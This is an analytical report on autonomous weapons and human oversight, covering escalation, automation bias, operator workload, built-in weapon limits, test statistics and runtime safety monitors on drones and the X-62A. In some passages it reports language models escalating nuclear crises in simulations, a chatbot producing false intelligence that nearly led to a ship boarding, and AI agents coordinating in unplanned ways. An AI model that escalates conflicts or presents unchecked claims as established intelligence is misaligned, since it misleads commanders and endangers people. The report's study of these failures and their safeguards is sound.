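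It remains unclear why the models escalated in these simulations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed AI players with a long-standing border dispute, and they answer the title's question with "We Don't Know." The models might have learned to favour dramatic endings from histories and novels. The prompts might have pushed them towards toughness, or the list of available actions might have made escalation look like the expected way to play. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the crisis with one feature changed at a time.

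These results are weak evidence about how a weapon's control software behaves. A language model in these games reads a briefing in prose and writes an answer, whereas a weapon's software takes in radar tracks or camera images, classifies objects and chooses among a few actions, such as tracking, firing and returning to base. The Phalanx gun cannot threaten, bluff, trade or go to war, as a language model playing a president can. Whatever makes a language model act to avoid looking weak has no counterpart in a rule that opens fire on fast objects heading for the ship. The simulations also run in turns, so they do not test what happens when a reply arrives before anybody has read the last message.

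A weapon can follow a dangerous reply rule without any of the reasoning in Payne's transcripts, as the two booksellers' pricing programs showed. Even if a language model escalated in every game, engineers couldn't infer from that whether a particular patrol boat returns 0.9 or 1.2 shots for each one it receives.

The simulations are more relevant to the software that advises commanders. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors already offer command systems that assign tasks to drones and propose sequences of attack, and that these companies have partnered with leading AI developers. A language model's tendency to escalate matters less in such systems if a person checks its recommendations carefully.

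### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In war games run by Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, players responded more mildly to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft than to the loss of a crewed one. This is the strongest evidence that uncrewed weapons could calm a crisis, and it fits RAND's argument that losing machines gives a government less reason to retaliate. It is also some evidence that governments could back down more easily after a fight between machines alone.

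However, the lack of a crew can also make the first attack more likely. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, one cause of the escalation in RAND's game was that people feel little reluctance to attack uncrewed craft.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters a navy attacks crewed vessels 50 times and the victims retaliate 60% of the time, which makes 30 retaliations. If the vessels have no crews, the navy attacks 250 times and the victims retaliate 20% of the time, which makes 50. Total retaliations rise even though a smaller share of attacks leads to retaliation. If the navy attacked uncrewed vessels only 100 times, there would be 20 retaliations. Lin-Greenberg's finding concerns the response to a loss, so estimating the total also requires separate evidence on the number of attacks.

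His games also measured how people respond. A machine that returns fire automatically may not distinguish between crewed and uncrewed attackers unless its designers deliberately add that distinction. The calming effect therefore depends on a pause in which someone learns that nobody has died.

### The Chinese cargo ship

The most serious publicly reported near miss involved advice from a chatbot rather than an autonomous weapon. CNN revealed it on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In the spring, while the United States was at war with Iran, its forces had received an intelligence report about a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. According to the report, the vessel had parts for a nuclear weapons programme on board.

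An analyst at a US special operations command had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays CNN's account. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and other officials treated it like any other report.

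Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the mistake. They called the operation off.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A reader can recognize a chatbot's answer on a screen and might think to check it. Once the same claim appears in the usual format of an intelligence report, a commander has little reason to suspect that it rests on one program's reading of a cargo list. The error passed from the analyst to the people preparing the boarding before anyone caught it.

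CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to its request for comment. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, names Iran as the destination, credits a senior analyst with stopping the operation, and reports that China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The outline of the story seems fairly solid, but details that appear only in later retellings deserve less trust.

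One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but the crew might have let the Americans search the ship, and China might have responded only with a protest. A forced boarding during a war in the region would still have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, and the American government would have had no evidence to justify it.

The case shows that human review is valuable but may give little protection. Officials caught the error because a boarding takes time to organise and somebody used that time to look at the evidence. But the check came when aircraft were already flying, and officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for checking what AI produces, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. One source said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence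 services, and some officials described pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

A caught error is little evidence of how often people catch such errors. Out of 50 false reports a year, about five would reach commanders undetected if reviewers caught nine in ten, and 25 would if they caught half. To estimate the true rate, the armed forces would have to recheck a random sample of AI-assisted reports, including those that nobody had doubted.

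### How directly the evidence bears on weapons

Ranked by how closely each resembles a fight between opposing autonomous weapons, the main pieces of evidence come out as follows:

| Rank | Evidence | Autonomous weapons involved? | Did the two sides respond to each other? | Real event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RAND's game | Yes, on both sides | Yes | No |
| 2 | Lin-Greenberg's games | Uncrewed aircraft | People responded to a loss | No |
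| 3 | Chinese cargo ship | No | No, the US called it off | Yes |
| 4 | CSIS's experiment | AI in a rival's forces | No, the rival's moves were fixed | No |
| 5 | Language-model simulations | No | Yes | No |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. The cargo ship ranks above the CSIS experiment because a real error reached forces that were ready to act on it, although the error came from an adviser and did not involve an opposing machine. Someone who cares most about official decision-making could reasonably swap the two. The language-model simulations rank last because their software differs so much from a weapon's, even though their players respond to each other.

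Some other evidence involves the machines more directly but is less relevant to the question. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) put fully autonomous combat vehicles into a commercial tabletop game, but studied how well they fought in small engagements. A tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, reported by Breaking Defense, dealt with safety rules for uncrewed craft. Automated weapons have killed people by mistake, as in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, but the victims were on the weapons' own side. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that large groups of civilian AI agents had acted together in July in ways that nobody had planned.

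The top-ranked entry in the table is a single exploratory game in which people played the machines' owners. A more direct test would connect the control software of two independently built weapons in a simulator, vary the distance and the sensor errors, and count how often an exchange escalated. Two contractors working for the same government could build the opposing sides without seeing each other's code, since rival armed forces will not share their software.

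## How much can a human supervisor do in the time available?

In the toy model of return fire, a supervisor steps in after 60 seconds. A ship's crew defending against a missile may have much less time. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. If the radar first detects the missile at 25 km, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds at 900 metres a second.

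The crew cannot use all of that time, because the interceptor has to reach the missile. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 km away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The slower missile takes 67 seconds to reach that point and the faster one takes 22. The interceptor's own flight takes 5.6 seconds, which leaves about 61 or 17 seconds for everything before launch. With invented times for each step, the budget looks like this:

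| Step before launch | Assumed time | Running total | Fits into 61 s? | Fits into 17 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the track | 5 s | 5 s | Yes | Yes |
| One sailor identifies the object | 10 s | 15 s | Yes | Yes |
| Another sailor checks the result | 15 s | 30 s | Yes | No |
| The captain hears the case and decides | 15 s | 45 s | Yes | No |
| Somebody radios a warning and waits for a reply | 40 s | 85 s | No | No |

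One sailor can identify the faster missile with two seconds left to fire. The slower missile leaves enough time for the captain to decide, but not to wait for an answer by radio, which matters if the object is really a low-flying aircraft.

Sometimes there is too little time even without a human decision. Suppose the crew wants to check whether the first interceptor has hit, which takes three seconds, before firing another. The time available before the first launch falls to about 50 seconds against the slower missile and below zero against the faster one. Even a fully automatic ship would therefore have to fire both interceptors together at the faster missile.

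The time available also depends on the weather. CIMSEC, a think tank on maritime security, explains that temperature, humidity, wind and sea state strongly affect how radar energy travels. If the radar detects the missile only at 15 km, the crew has 28 seconds against the slower missile and less than six against the faster one. But an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second that appears on radar at 60 km takes five minutes to reach the ship, which is long enough for every step in the table.

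### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run, known as the fan-out, with a simple formula:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A machine's neglect time is how long it works acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If the neglect time is 90 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds, the operator can run 90/15 + 1 = 7 machines, because each machine can work alone for 90 seconds while the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other six.

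The formula assumes that the machines need attention one at a time. Each of the seven needs the operator for 15 of every 105 seconds, or a seventh of the time. If those periods fall at random, the chance that at least two machines need the operator at once is about 26%. With four machines, it is about 10%.

Combat makes the overlap much worse, because the same jamming or incoming salvo affects many machines at once. If all seven need attention at the same time, the last one waits 90 seconds for the operator. If each needs an answer within 20 seconds, the operator can deal with only one in time, so the practical fan-out falls from seven to one.

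An armed force can also raise its fan-out by supervising badly. By the formula, an operator who spends three seconds on each machine can run 31 of them, but the formula measures how many machines stay at work, not how good the operator's decisions are.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an American AI targeting tool, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This hundredfold gain per person doesn't measure how long anyone looked at each target.

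### Four designs for human oversight

When a supervisor runs out of time, the result depends on what the weapon does by default. If each attack needs approval, the weapon holds fire until somebody gives it. With a veto window, the weapon displays its target and fires after, say, 20 seconds unless somebody objects.

Suppose 12 objects approach at once, 11 of them enemy drones and one a friendly aircraft. The operator has 20 seconds and needs five to check each object, so they can check only four. If the checks are always right, the approval rule protects the friendly aircraft but lets seven or eight enemy drones through. Under the veto rule, the weapon attacks all eight unchecked objects, and there is a two-in-three chance that the friendly aircraft is among them. Losing the radio link has the same effect as a slow operator, since a weapon under the approval rule holds fire while one under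 the veto rule shoots.

A commander can instead authorize the weapon in advance to attack certain kinds of object in a certain area without further approval. Somebody still judges what it may attack, but does so hours earlier, when there is time to consult a lawyer or look at a map of airline routes. The Navy treats its own officers in a similar way. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes a principle of central planning and decentralized execution, which lets local commanders react when there is very little time.

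In the last design, the mode changes with the phase of a conflict. A crew might approve each attack in peacetime, switch to automatic fire during a large raid and switch back afterwards. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the American military built automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. He adds that a quick return to human control is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area.

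The mix of aircraft and missiles can change greatly during a war. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews could have expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An automatic mode that suits the missiles may be a poor choice for the aircraft, so the crew has to notice when the mix changes. If it switches to automatic too late, a surprise attack gets through, and if it switches back too late, it may shoot down friendly aircraft.

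American policy allows all four designs, so the choice falls largely to the armed services and their commanders.

### Aegis and its preset rules

Aegis, the air defence system on American cruisers and destroyers, is a working example of authority granted in advance. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. The *AEGIS CIC Air Defense Simulation Thesis* lists an 11-person air defence team on a cruiser that coordinates the defence of a battle group. If one team member spent ten seconds on each of 100 tracks, checking them all once would take almost 17 minutes.

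The crew therefore delegates some of the work to software through rules that the Navy calls doctrine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these rules. One automatically sends an IFF query to aircraft in a chosen area. Another labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, course and IFF reply. A third removes false tracks, such as weather clutter, from the display. The crew can activate these rules separately or together.

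Two further rules concern firing. Under Auto SM, named after the Standard Missile, the software picks out threatening targets and a person decides whether to fire. Under Auto-Special, the software fires at anything that meets the preset conditions, and a person can halt the engagement. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the Navy's technical manuals, describes how people enter doctrine by hand to adjust the automatic reactions to suit the threat and the surroundings.

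The captain sets these conditions beforehand. A hypothetical rule would be to fire at any object that is within 20 km, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, heading for the ship and not giving a friendly IFF reply. A climbing airliner fails the altitude condition, and a helicopter fails the speed condition. But a friendly jet that returns low and fast with a broken transponder meets all five. The captain could add conditions to protect the jet, although each one would give an attacker another way to avoid being fired on. Even under the existing rule, the system would not fire at a missile flying at 240 metres a second.

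Preset rules also go out of date. A rule that was sensible at dawn may be dangerous at noon if friendly aircraft have changed their route, so it matters that somebody on board can halt the firing. Scharre makes this point in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, where he rejects the argument that Aegis is a precedent for unsupervised offensive weapons. He says the two would be comparable only if the Navy pointed a ship at enemy territory, switched it to Auto-Special and sent everybody ashore.

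Work describes one weapon of that kind, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared unintended engagements, especially with larger search areas and longer missions. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

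### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, a year earlier.

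Accounts differ on whether the Aegis system aboard the *Vincennes* was at fault. The Forge blames Aegis for misidentifying the airliner, but CSET reports that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues give the same account as CSET, but this is not independent confirmation because Lauren Kahn co-wrote both. CSET's version is still more convincing because it specifies what the system displayed and what the crew reported.

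Explanations for the crew's mistake also vary. Kahn and colleagues treat it as people rejecting a correct machine, while Work attributes it to cognitive overload and thinks better software for combining the data might have prevented it. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses the shootdown as a case study of how flaws in buying and developing military software lead to accidents. All three could be partly right, because a crew under fire is more likely to misread a correct number if the designers made it hard to find.

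Whatever the cause, people looked at the data and chose to fire, so human approval did not prevent the error. The invented rule above would have ruled out firing on a climbing airliner. But such a rule is easy to write with hindsight, and a captain who expected an air attack might have set looser conditions.

Human procedures can be so rigid that a sailor who follows them exercises no more judgement than Auto-Special would. CSET quotes a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, which warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. The manual still instructs crews that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

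### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with some of its features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice supposedly from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

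People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people trust it too readily, so a short introductory course could do harm.

But changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to somebody else. A trained operator who knows the aircraft has less reason to do so.

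In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

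Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 trials should have had AI advice. They count 516, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

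In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. On a real console, the recommendation may appear first, which would probably make it harder to resist. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Omission may be the greater danger for someone who watches a weapon for hours and rarely has to act. The Forge gives the example of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 in 1972, whose crew were busy with a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had begun a slow descent. The crash killed 101 people.

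### Training, displays and workload

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures are a reason to improve it. Their strongest quantitative evidence is the cadets' results. If training explained the whole difference, it would reduce the number of wrong recommendations people accept from 18 in every 100 to about eight.

It is far from certain that the training caused the difference, because nobody assigned it at random. The cadets had volunteered for the survey, knew more about AI and took part three years after the civilians. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, so skill at recognising aircraft does not fully explain it. Still, a trial that gave the training to half of a group of cadets, chosen at random, would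 be much better evidence.

Information about a system's reliability also changes behaviour. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the cadets were following a label that had no connection with accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Such a label would help a warship's crew only if the system had been tested in conditions similar to the fight they were in.

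The evidence for better displays comes more from accidents than from measurements. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, a flurry of warnings made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, according to CSET. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that designs work best when they make people check the machine's output independently, and that complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust. A console could have the sailor enter an identification before it shows the software's. If that took ten seconds, the crew would have time for it against the slower missile in the opening example, but it would use most of the 17 seconds available against the faster one.

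Workload has a smaller measured effect than one might expect. In the nine-country experiment, participants followed AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds added time pressure and also hid more of the aircraft, so relying more on advice could have been reasonable. The experiment also showed participants one aircraft at a time, while the fan-out problem comes from many demands at once. In the earlier calculation, cutting each operator's load from seven machines to four would reduce the chance of overlapping demands from 26% to 10%, but the same fleet would need 75% more operators.

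More accurate machines can be harder to supervise. Another review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 999 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. Exercises could include planted errors, so that operators practise rejecting recommendations from a system that is usually right.

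Armed forces can improve oversight through staffing and training even after they buy a weapon. The US Army and Navy, for example, have supervised similar systems very differently. CSET describes how several qualified Navy sailors take part in identifying an Aegis target and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode, while the Army encouraged Patriot crews to trust the machine. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, which is true of the sensors and much of the software. Extra staff also cannot lengthen the 17 seconds available against a fast missile, so in that case most of the human judgement has to go into the rules that the captain sets beforehand.

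## What limits can be built into a weapon, and how far can they be tested?

When there is no time to judge each attack, a commander can still decide beforehand how much a weapon is able to do. The main limits cover the area in which it may attack, how long it stays armed, which types of target it may attack and how many attacks it may make. Its fail-safe state is what it does when it loses contact, malfunctions or receives an order to halt. For a crewless patrol boat, the settings might look like this:

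| Limit | Example | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | No firing outside a 10 km by 10 km box | Attacks on shipping elsewhere | False satellite signals shift the box |
| Duration | The gun locks after six hours | Attacks after the situation has changed | The situation changes in the second hour |
| Target type | Only small boats moving fast | Attacks on ferries | A coastguard launch also fits |
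| Number of attacks | Two, then a person must re-arm the gun | A long exchange of fire | A third attacker gets through |
| Fail-safe state | Hold fire and return after a minute without contact | Attacks that nobody can stop | The enemy jams the link on purpose |

Suppose a drone searches 50 square kilometres with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and mistakes one vehicle in 200 for a target. It will make an average of 0.5 mistaken attacks per mission, or 0.1 if the commander cuts the area to 10 square kilometres. If snow raises the error rate to one in 20, the average over the larger area rises to five, but a limit of one attack per mission would still prevent more than one mistaken attack. A loitering munition can attack only once because it destroys itself, while a boat with a full magazine can attack repeatedly unless a limit is set.

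A time limit also restricts the area a weapon can reach. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second for ten minutes can reach any point within 30 km of its launch site, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Halving the time cuts that area by three quarters.

The American directive calls for limits on time and area, but in an exchange of fire a cap on shots does more to limit escalation. In the toy model, when each side returns 1.2 shots for every shot it receives, the exchange reaches 237 shots per cycle after a minute. If A's gun cannot fire more than five shots per cycle, B never returns more than six, and the exchange stays at that level. A cap on one side therefore restrains both, and neither machine has to assess the other's intent. The drawback is that A is also limited to five shots per cycle when the attack is real. Reaching the cap could also trigger a wider pause.

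### The Hague rules of 1907

Rules requiring built-in limits on weapons are older than software. A contact mine explodes when something touches it, with no human decision at that moment, and mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking civilian vessels after the fighting ended. In response, the Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 set three technical rules. An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

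Each rule prescribes a fail-safe state, and an engineer can test whether a mine is harmless after an hour. The navies' duties are much vaguer. They must "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and announce the danger zones of mines they no longer watch as soon as military needs permit.

The convention was also easy to escape, because it applied only if every state in the war was a party, and states without suitable mines could keep using the old ones while they converted them "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it did influence customary law on sea mines. It covers only contact mines, which leaves out modern influence mines that react to a passing ship without touching it. The wording about contact aged badly because it described a mechanism, but "harmless within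 an hour of losing control" describes a result and could apply to a drone as it stands.

### When the link is cut

A drone that loses its radio link can return, circle and wait, land, destroy itself or carry on. The right choice depends on the machine and on what a person has already decided. A boat can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its safe state may be a holding circle. If a pilot has picked the target and the drone is on its last 500 metres, carrying on completes a human decision, but a drone that is still searching could attack an object that nobody has judged.

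Radio links often drop out briefly, so a designer would probably make the drone respond in stages. It might ignore a gap of five seconds, hold fire after 20 and head home after two minutes.

If drones are built to return when they lose their link, an enemy who knows this can send them home with a jammer. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 flights. If those drones return, 40 attacks go ahead. If they continue on their own, all 100 go ahead, but nobody can recall the 60. If operators would have called off 5% of attacks because a friendly unit or a civilian had appeared, they would have stopped three of those 60. A commander who is losing ground may well accept those three attacks in order to carry out the other 57.

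Jamming in Ukraine pushes designers towards autonomy and also removes the chance of recalling a drone. The captured Russian V2U drones are the extreme case, since they have no link that could be jammed or used to recall them. Jamming satellite navigation also weakens the area limit, because the drone must then work out its position from camera images or motion sensors, and may get it wrong.

Designers can also use controls that need no radio. Both armies fly drones that unroll an optical fibre behind them, which keeps the operator connected but limits the range to the length of the cable. A timer can disarm a drone after, say, three minutes of searching. The operator cannot recall it during that time, but jamming cannot prolong the search.

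### Why testing cannot carry the whole burden

All these limits have to work, and so does the software that operates within them. The 3/n rule of thumb for encounters without escalation applies to weapons tests too. If a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% shows where the rule comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

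The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 trials a day, that takes just over four years. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 in all to support the same claim.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. At that rate, a force that engages 200 drones a day would have one failure every 50 days on average. Commercial aviation's standard for its worst failures is far stricter, at about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). By the same rule, showing through testing alone that an aircraft meets this standard would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years.

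Testing is still a good way to find frequent failures, since 300 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Simulation can supply many more trials, but real machines behave differently from simulated ones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found such differences when it moved AI pilots from simulated fighters to a real one (*ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

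The calculation also assumes that the weapon stays the same and that the trials resemble the war. Strictly, the count of trials should start again after every software change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that AI can fail abruptly in conditions outside its training, including when the changes would seem irrelevant to a person. They imagine a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Tuning it to perform well there may make it worse in the tropics, and the European tests would not detect the decline.

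An enemy makes this harder by looking for conditions that the testers missed. Suppose a weapon fails once in 10,000 encounters under test conditions but once in 50 against a new decoy. If the decoy appears in only 5% of encounters, the overall failure rate is about 11 in 10,000. Once the enemy notices that the decoy works and uses it in every encounter, the rate rises to 200 times the tested one, and the 30,000 clean trials no longer reflect the conditions the weapon faces.

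### Simple software that watches complex software

If engineers cannot show that complex software is safe, they can put simpler software around it. Engineers call one common version the Simplex architecture, and it works in four steps:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A runtime monitor checks the machine's position, speed and other measurable quantities.
3. A switching rule determines whether the machine could still stay within its limits after that action.
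4. If it could not, a simple backup controller takes over with a well-understood manoeuvre, such as braking.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor does not depend on how the complex controller reaches its decisions. Engineers can therefore replace the controller without verifying the monitor again, which partly solves the problem of restarting the count.

The switching rule has to act well before the machine reaches the limit. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe.

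For a drone flying straight at a boundary at 50 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is:

50 × 0.5 + 50² / (2 × 5) = 25 + 250 = 275 m

At 50 metres a second, the monitor must take control 275 metres before the boundary. At 100 metres a second, that distance rises to 1,050 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A fixed-wing drone cannot brake to a standstill, so it turns instead. At 50 metres a second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 255 metres. With the same reaction time, the monitor must take control about 280 metres before the boundary.

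A very simple monitor could keep the drone at least 275 metres from every boundary, whatever its speed and direction. In a box two kilometres square, the drone could not use 47% of the area. A monitor that sets the distance according to the drone's current speed and direction wastes much less of the area, but engineers have more to verify.

Both monitors depend on correct measurements. If the drone's position may be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor has to act 50 metres earlier. If an enemy's false satellite signals move the apparent position by a kilometre, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

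### Ground-collision avoidance in service

The monitor with the best operational record supervises human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the problem in time but could not move the controls, so he ordered the student three times by radio to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

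Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the dozen F-16s. The small differences may just reflect when each organisation counted. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions deserves more caution, because the laboratory helped to develop it.

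This is strong evidence that a monitor can work in daily service for years. But the ground stays where the map shows it, and the system does not face an enemy trying to deceive it. Pilots can also override the system if it is wrong, while nobody can override a monitor on a drone without a communications link.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to fly experimental control software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the total had reached 21 flights by September 2023, when the aircraft also flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that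 was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

The Air Force allowed unproven software to do this because of a monitor from the late 1990s. The monitor tracks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot on board. With that protection, the laboratory's engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours.

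Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and Breaking Defense reports DARPA's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. These results are good, but they come from only 21 flights. By the rule above, a failure rate of up to about 13% per flight is still plausible after that many clean flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights did not all test the same system. The pilots' record also does not show how often the automatic trips intervened.

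A safety trip ends the test, which is acceptable over a desert range but less so in a fight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ reaches one and the backup has full control. The monitor flew on the X-62A in 14 test scenarios in September 2024, in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and its pilot.

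Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Their mathematical proof that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe assumes a simplified aircraft flying without wind. The real aircraft responded to commands with a slight delay, which caused the overshoot. Such a proof can therefore replace thousands of trials only to the extent that the real machine behaves like the model.

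A human flew those tests. The evidence for pairing similar monitors with neural networks comes from simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a monitor steered a simulated X-62 away from another aircraft. In a case study in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), a monitor prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This is encouraging for machines of the same force, which can all carry the same checks, but an opponent's aircraft would not carry them.

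The flight tests have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what the X-62A still lacked: real sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026. The target was a real T-38 jet, and a safety pilot was on board (New Atlas, *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*). The Air Force also tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

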